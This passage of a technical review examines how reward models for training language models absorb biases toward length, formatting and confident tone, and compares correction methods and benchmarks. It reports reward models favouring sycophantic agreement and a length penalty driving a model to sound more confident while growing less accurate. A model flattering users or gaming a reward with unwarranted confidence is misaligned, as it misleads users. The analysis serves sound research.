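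Suppose sympathetic openings bring users back more often. If profit alone justifies a reward, the developer may reward these openings, and could reward flattery for the same reason. If a route has to serve the purpose of the response, returning users matter only as evidence that the responses helped them. This evidence is weak, as the example of the pantry that ordered ever larger bags of crisps shows.

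Defenders of engagement can fairly say that an assistant nobody enjoys using helps nobody, and that developers need revenue to provide one, but neither point shows that a particular way of increasing engagement is necessary. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) quotes a legal test of whether some less discriminatory practice "achieves the same utility". If the same test were applied to style, a developer who wants to keep flattery would have to show that accurate advice in a friendly tone couldn't bring back as many users. Flattery may pass easily if the developer defines utility as hours of use, so the purpose has to be fixed before anyone applies the test.

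Cost can bias a standard in the opposite direction. Short responses are cheaper to produce, so a developer may be tempted to define brevity as quality. Users often benefit from brevity too, through lower prices and less reading, and a company may reasonably limit what it spends on each response. But the cost of a safety warning is no evidence that the response is better without it. If the developer measures cost separately from quality, others can see whether a response was shortened to help the reader or to save money.

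### The standards compared

The table compares these standards with those based on the rater's own judgement. "Keep" means the reward model should retain the credit raters gave the edit, and "remove" means it should not. The two rows for permitted pathways assume that the only resolving variable is information and the only proxy is a false impression, either that the writer is an expert or that an error is absent. Truth-tracking here means helping raters tell good responses from bad ones.

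| Standard | Add useful advice | Add headings | State the false claim more confidently | Open with a sympathetic line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Informed preference | Keep if raters still want it after checking | Keep if raters still want them when they know the advice is the same | Remove | Depends on when and how raters reflect |
| Unambiguous choice | Keep if raters choose it in every frame | Keep if headings are part of the answer | Remove after excluding raters who missed the error | Keep if part of the answer and consistently chosen |
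| Permitted pathways, sceptic's default | Keep | Remove, unless easier reading is added to the list | Remove | Remove, unless enjoyment is added to the list |
| Permitted pathways, benevolent default | Keep | Keep, except for any false impression of expertise | Remove | Keep, unless it hides errors |
| Truth-tracking | Keep if the advice is correct | Keep if they help raters check the answer | Remove | No verdict, unless it makes raters less critical |
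| Written standards | Keep if correct and relevant | Keep as a tie-breaker under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines | Remove | Keep if it is not flattery |
| **Agreement or conflict** | Agreement, if the advice is sound and wanted | Partial conflict, mainly over whether easier reading counts | Agreement, except for deference | Conflict |

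## What each case requires of training and testing

After a developer decides which effects of style a reward model should keep, how to remove the others depends on why style predicts the labels. Rebalancing the data is enough only when style happens to co-occur with the qualities raters prefer. If style itself influences the raters, the developer has to overrule them, change how they rate, or make the credit for style depend on what the user asked for.

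### Two ways to balance the data

In the invented example, a long response beats a short one 65% of the time in both cases. One remedy is to balance the data so that long and short responses are complete equally often. A developer can do this with existing data by giving rare combinations more weight. Complete short responses make up 10% of the data and need a weight of 2.5 to reach 25%, while complete long ones make up 40% and need a weight of 0.625. Estimates become noisier because a few responses have much more weight than the rest, and 1,000 weighted ratings are about as precise as 640 ordinary ones. Someone also has to record which responses are complete.

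Another remedy requires only the response lengths. The developer discards some of the comparisons that the long response won, keeping 35 of every 65, so that long and short responses win equally often. The table shows how often the long response wins in each version of the data.

| Training data | Co-occurrence case, all pairs | Co-occurrence case, equally complete pairs | Influence case, all pairs | Influence case, equally complete pairs |
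|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Completeness balanced across lengths | 50% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Some wins by long responses discarded | 50% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

Balancing completeness helps only in the co-occurrence case. Discarding some of the longer responses' wins removes the influence of length where there is one, but in the co-occurrence case it will teach a reward model that can recognise completeness to penalise length, even though no rater did. Raters split evenly between long and short responses that were equally complete, but in the remaining data the long one wins only 35% of those comparisons.

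A developer who doesn't know which case applies can pad some short responses and ask people to compare them with unpadded ones. The padded responses win 50% of the time in the co-occurrence case and 65% in the influence case. Adding these labels to the training data weakens the reward model's false link between length and preference in the co-occurrence case, but reinforces its preference for longer responses in the influence case.

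### Labels assigned without asking people

Collecting new human labels is expensive, so several methods alter the responses and assign the new labels without human annotators. An early example, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), moves responses between prompts. For a question about sleep, it takes the two original responses and four more that models wrote for two other questions, say about tax and bread. These six responses make 15 pairs, of which the original pair keeps its human label. In eight pairs, a response about sleep is paired with one about tax or bread and is automatically labeled the winner. In the other six, both responses are off topic and the pair is labeled a tie.

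Length can't predict the 14 new labels, so adding them weakens the correlation between length and winning. The method also doesn't need a list of unwanted features, because it treats any feature that would look the same under another prompt as an artifact. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't always tell whether such artifacts affect the labels. They then assume that the desired behaviour is for artifacts to have no effect.

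Their further claim that training on the enlarged dataset removes the arrow from artifact to label is too strong, because the original human labels are still in the data. In the influence case, a flexible reward model could fit all 15 pairs by rewarding length only in responses that address the prompt. It would score relevant responses above off-topic ones, give off-topic responses equal scores, and still score the longer of two relevant responses higher.

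The method improved results on standard tests. The accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a set of response comparisons in which one response is designated as better. A language model trained with this reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Neither result shows whether length had influenced the original raters.

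Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, combines ties with comparisons of content. It pairs each answer with a rewrite that is better or worse on one attribute, such as factuality, and labels the better version the winner. It then places rewritten and original pairs under an unrelated question and labels them ties. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the tie should teach the reward model to give no credit for the extra length. Before training, the researchers keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong. They report that average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

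In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) separate length from content more directly. They make pairs with the same content but different lengths by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases. They also make pairs of similar length but different content, for instance by deleting details or replacing facts. They count two responses as equally long if both fall in the same one of five length bands, and they use a classifier to check whether a rewrite keeps the meaning.

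Kim and colleagues use the same-content rewrites to find labels to revise. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response, A, to a short one, B. The researchers change the length of each response while keeping its meaning. If the reward model changes its choice in more than half of the comparisons, they conclude that it originally chose A for its length. They then add a training pair in which B beats a version of A cut to B's length.

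These reversals show that the reward model relied on length, but not that B is the better response. Kim and colleagues assume that when two responses are equally long, any remaining preference reflects the quality of their content. But a reward model that had learned only length would give B and the shortened A nearly equal scores, and incidental differences in wording would determine which scored higher. If A is complete and B is not, raters in the co-occurrence case would pick the shortened A 75% of the time, so training on the revised label could teach the opposite of what they prefer.

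Asking people about the shortened pair would prevent that mistake. It wouldn't help in the influence case, because those raters ignore completeness and would split evenly between two responses of the same length. Someone else would have to judge the content.

### Which ties to use

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth including, since each added tie makes training longer. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Each response's implicit reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. To create a tie, they take the preferred response, change only features they consider spurious, and pair the result with the original. Each version is equally likely to be labelled the winner.

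A tie does nothing if the model already gives both versions the same implicit reward. Let m be the gap between the two rewards. For a simplified model, and assuming that the style differences follow a normal distribution, Moya and colleagues derive:

expected reduction in reliance on spurious features ∝ m × tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a gap of 2 helps about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5, so the developer can run the trained model on every candidate tie and keep those with the largest gaps.

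The researchers tested this rule by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus a random term. Seven other features, such as the age of the building, correlated with value in the training data, and they reversed this correlation in the test data. With 500 selected ties, the model was 92.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the safer response was always correct, but it usually had more emoji in the training data and fewer in the test data. Selecting ties raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

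Both tasks are co-occurrence cases by design, because a formula or a safety label determined the right answer and nobody reacted to the emoji. Moya and colleagues assume throughout that preferences depend only on the core features, and they leave open how to construct reliable ties. Reliability matters more when ties are selected for having the largest score gaps. If an edit accidentally removes useful content, the model will often score the two versions very differently, so faulty ties may be selected disproportionately.

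In the influence case, a large gap may also mean that raters would strongly prefer one version. A developer will want to overrule them if that version's confident tone hides an error. But the rule treats both situations the same way, so the tie would also discard a preference worth keeping when the version has headings that help people find the advice.

None of the four methods uses human judgments of the altered pairs. The table shows where each method gets its new labels and when those labels would train the reward model incorrectly.

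| Method | Source of the new labels | When the labels would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| RRM, by Liu and colleagues | On-topic responses beat off-topic ones, and two off-topic responses tie | One of two off-topic responses is false or harmful |
| Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues | A language model makes one version better, and answers to unrelated questions tie | The listed attributes omit something users value, such as warmth |
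| Pairs matched on length or content, by Kim and colleagues | The reward model's reversals, and edits that make the content worse | The reward model misjudges content at equal length |
| Selected ties, by Moya and colleagues | Versions that differ only in features considered spurious tie | The edit removes something useful |

### Length as part of the request

Another approach makes length count when the user has asked for a particular length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues presented a reward model that separates people's preferences about meaning from requirements about length in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026). They had found that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow explicit instructions about length. They therefore use training data to teach the reward model both to rely less on length in general and to recognise whether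 a response meets a length requirement.

When a prompt states a length, a developer can check the response by counting, without disputing any rater's taste. For prompts that don't mention length, Bu and colleagues' adaptive reward model estimates how much length should matter, but it learns this from the raters' own choices. If padding sways raters on questions that seem to call for detail, the estimate will include that influence.

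### When accuracy should fall

Suppose a developer succeeds in replacing a reward model that judges by length with one that judges by completeness. The usual test is to see how often the new model agrees with human labels it hasn't seen before. Under the example's coin-toss rule, a response wins half the time plus half of its lead in approval. Choosing the longer response agrees with 65% of labels in both cases. Choosing the complete response over the incomplete one agrees with:

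co-occurrence case: 50% + (80% − 30%)/2 = 75%

influence case: 50% + (64% − 46%)/2 = 59%

Among pairs that differ in the feature the model uses, the same correction therefore raises accuracy by 10 points in the co-occurrence case and lowers it by 6 in the influence case. Over all random pairs, with the model guessing when the responses don't differ in that feature, accuracy rises from 57.5% to 62.5% in the co-occurrence case and falls from 57.5% to 54.5% in the influence case.

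If the target is completeness, then in both cases the new model is right about every pair where only one response is complete. Its accuracy on the labels falls in the influence case because those labels include the raters' preference for length. A developer who keeps whichever model best predicts the labels will therefore go back to the one that judges by length. But falling accuracy isn't evidence of success, since a model that has become worse will also agree with fewer labels.

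Changing how people rate can make the test more useful. Suppose raters in the influence case must list what the user needs and check each response against the list, and this leads half of them to judge by completeness. The completeness model now agrees with 67% of their labels, while the length model still agrees with 65%. The completeness model does better once more than three-eighths of raters have switched to judging by completeness. Both the training and test data need new labels, because the length model would still score higher on the old test labels.

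### Tests where style and quality conflict

The two models differ most clearly when a complete short response is compared with an incomplete long one. Only 2% of random pairs in the example are of this kind, so an ordinary test includes few of them. Raters choose the complete response in 75% of these pairs in the co-occurrence case, but in only 35% in the influence case. The result of a conflict test therefore depends heavily on who decides which response is correct.

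RM-Bench itself designates the better response in each pair. Its pairs cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. The better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split and the plainer style in the Hard split, while both responses have the same level of style in the Normal split. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares three ways of correcting a reward model called FsfairX without retraining it. The first subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character in the response. The second, a calibration method from Huang and colleagues, estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that estimate. The third, the paper's own method, finds neurons in the model whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text and similar features, and sets each neuron's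 activity to its median.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 points |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 22.8 points |
| Calibration for length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 points |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 39.9 points |

Calibration is easily the best method on the Hard split. But it lowered FsfairX's accuracy on the Easy split by almost 29 points, so the model went from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones. The same calibration reduced the gap between the splits from 41.0 points to 2.6 on another reward model, GRM, so a method that is too strong for one model can be about right for another. The paper presents its own method as avoiding the trade-off between Easy and Hard accuracy, which it did on FsfairX by leaving the preference for style almost unchanged.

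A newer benchmark, Arena-StyleConflict, uses human votes as the correct answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built it from votes on Chatbot Arena. They sampled 1,000 pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter chose the shorter one. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would therefore score 100%.

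Selecting pairs by which response won also makes the scores hard to interpret, even in the co-occurrence case. In the invented example, the short response wins 35 of every 100 comparisons with a long one. In 3 of these, only the short response is complete. In 16, the two are equally complete and the short one won by chance. In the other 16, only the long response is complete, but the rater happened to prefer the short one. A reward model that judges completeness perfectly would get the first 3 right, half of the next 16, and none of the rest, for a score of 11 out of 35, or 31%. In the influence case, it would score 20%.

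A score below 50% on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence of bias, and a large improvement could come from correction or overcorrection. BiasReducer edits the last layer of a reward model so that its scores depend less on attributes such as length and confidence. The version that combines several edits raised the average score of five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard split. Scores on both tests rise when a reward model shifts towards plainer responses, so they can't show whether the shift went too far.

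As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues choose how far to edit each attribute by checking that accuracy on held-out preference labels doesn't fall by more than a fixed amount. This is sensible in the co-occurrence case. In the influence case, removing the raters' real preference for length must reduce that accuracy, so the limit also restricts how much of that preference the method can remove.

They also trained language models with the edited rewards and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the results. Training Qwen3-4B with one edited reward model instead of the original cut its average response from 331 words to 285 and raised its quality score from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average fell from 318 words to 291 with almost no change in quality. These results are evidence against serious overcorrection, though the quality scores came from another language model.

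### Overcorrection

Fein and colleagues propose that length should not affect reward among equally correct solutions, which is a narrower target than making reward independent of length. The newer reward models that penalised wordy but correct solutions miss even this target. For school mathematics, the answer key supplies the label, so the researchers can identify an unwanted effect without relying on raters or overruling their tastes.

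The difference between these targets matters for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalised wordy solutions. On the varied responses in RewardBench2, its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length. A developer who saw only this figure might conclude that the model still favoured length itself, rather than the better content of many long responses, and penalise length further, which would make its mistakes in mathematics worse.

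To correct the effect in either direction, Fein and colleagues give a reward model concise and wordy versions of correct solutions, and average its internal state for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, that represents wordiness. They then remove the part of each internal state, h, that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

In an older reward model that favoured longer responses, this lowered the correlation on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31, the right direction for a model that had overcorrected. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

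Most of these tests use questions with checkable answers, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Their method also failed on sycophancy. The reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without drawbacks, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

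A correction can also look successful when responses to different prompts are pooled, but fail among responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the study by Fein and colleagues, tests Huang and colleagues' calibration both ways. Over pooled responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the correlation became negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before calibration. The within-prompt correlation matters more for training, because training rewards some responses over others to the same prompt.

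### Credit that moves to another feature

Removing one feature from a reward model can increase the model's reliance on others. Suppose that 80% of complete responses and 20% of incomplete ones have headings, and that headings and length are otherwise unrelated. In the co-occurrence case, a reward model given length and headings but not completeness will use both as clues to completeness. Among responses of the same length, approval is 22 points higher for those with headings. If a developer retrains the model without length, headings become the only clue, and the difference in predicted approval between responses with and without them rises to 30 points.

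In the influence case, headings have no effect on these raters, and a reward model trained with length as an input gives headings no points. If length is left out, the model learns to give headings 11 points, because responses with headings are more often long.

Subtracting a length term from a finished reward model avoids this particular problem, because it doesn't change how the model scores other features. The language model can still respond in unwanted ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and an added penalty:

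training reward = reward model score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The researchers trained four copies of the language model at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, these measures stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and measured sycophancy did not change significantly.

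The paper interprets this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, since reward models tend to score confident answers highly. But a language model could also drop hedges just to shorten its answers, even if confidence did not affect the reward. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work towards the right fact. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already gave wordy correct answers lower scores, so the added penalty may have made an existing overcorrection worse. The experiment shows that penalising length can make answers less accurate and more confident, but it does not establish why.

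No test that scores only a fixed set of responses could reliably have predicted the outcome. Suppose a developer uses the same corrected reward model to train two language models, one that pads its answers and one that hedges them. The penalty makes the first drop its padding and the second drop its warnings, but the reward model's benchmark scores are the same in both cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that, even if the test includes the true quality of every response, the same scores are compatible with a successful correction, a harmful shift to another feature, and an overcorrection, depending on which language model the developer starts with.

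The paper also reviews 30 published works on reducing such biases and finds that none reports enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of these findings come from the paper's own re-evaluations. Another twelve found that quality improved after training or selection, but did not track other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after training or selection.

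The paper's remedy is to test the responses that result from using the corrected reward model, either to train a language model briefly or to choose the best of several responses. Developers should run the test with at least two different starting models and track confidence and sycophancy as well as length. The test can rule out a shift only among the features they measure.

They also need a measure of quality, and in the influence case that measure can't just be another vote by the same kind of raters. Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked errors in assertive answers. Raters like them might prefer the shorter, more confident responses from the length-penalty experiment and miss much of the drop in accuracy.
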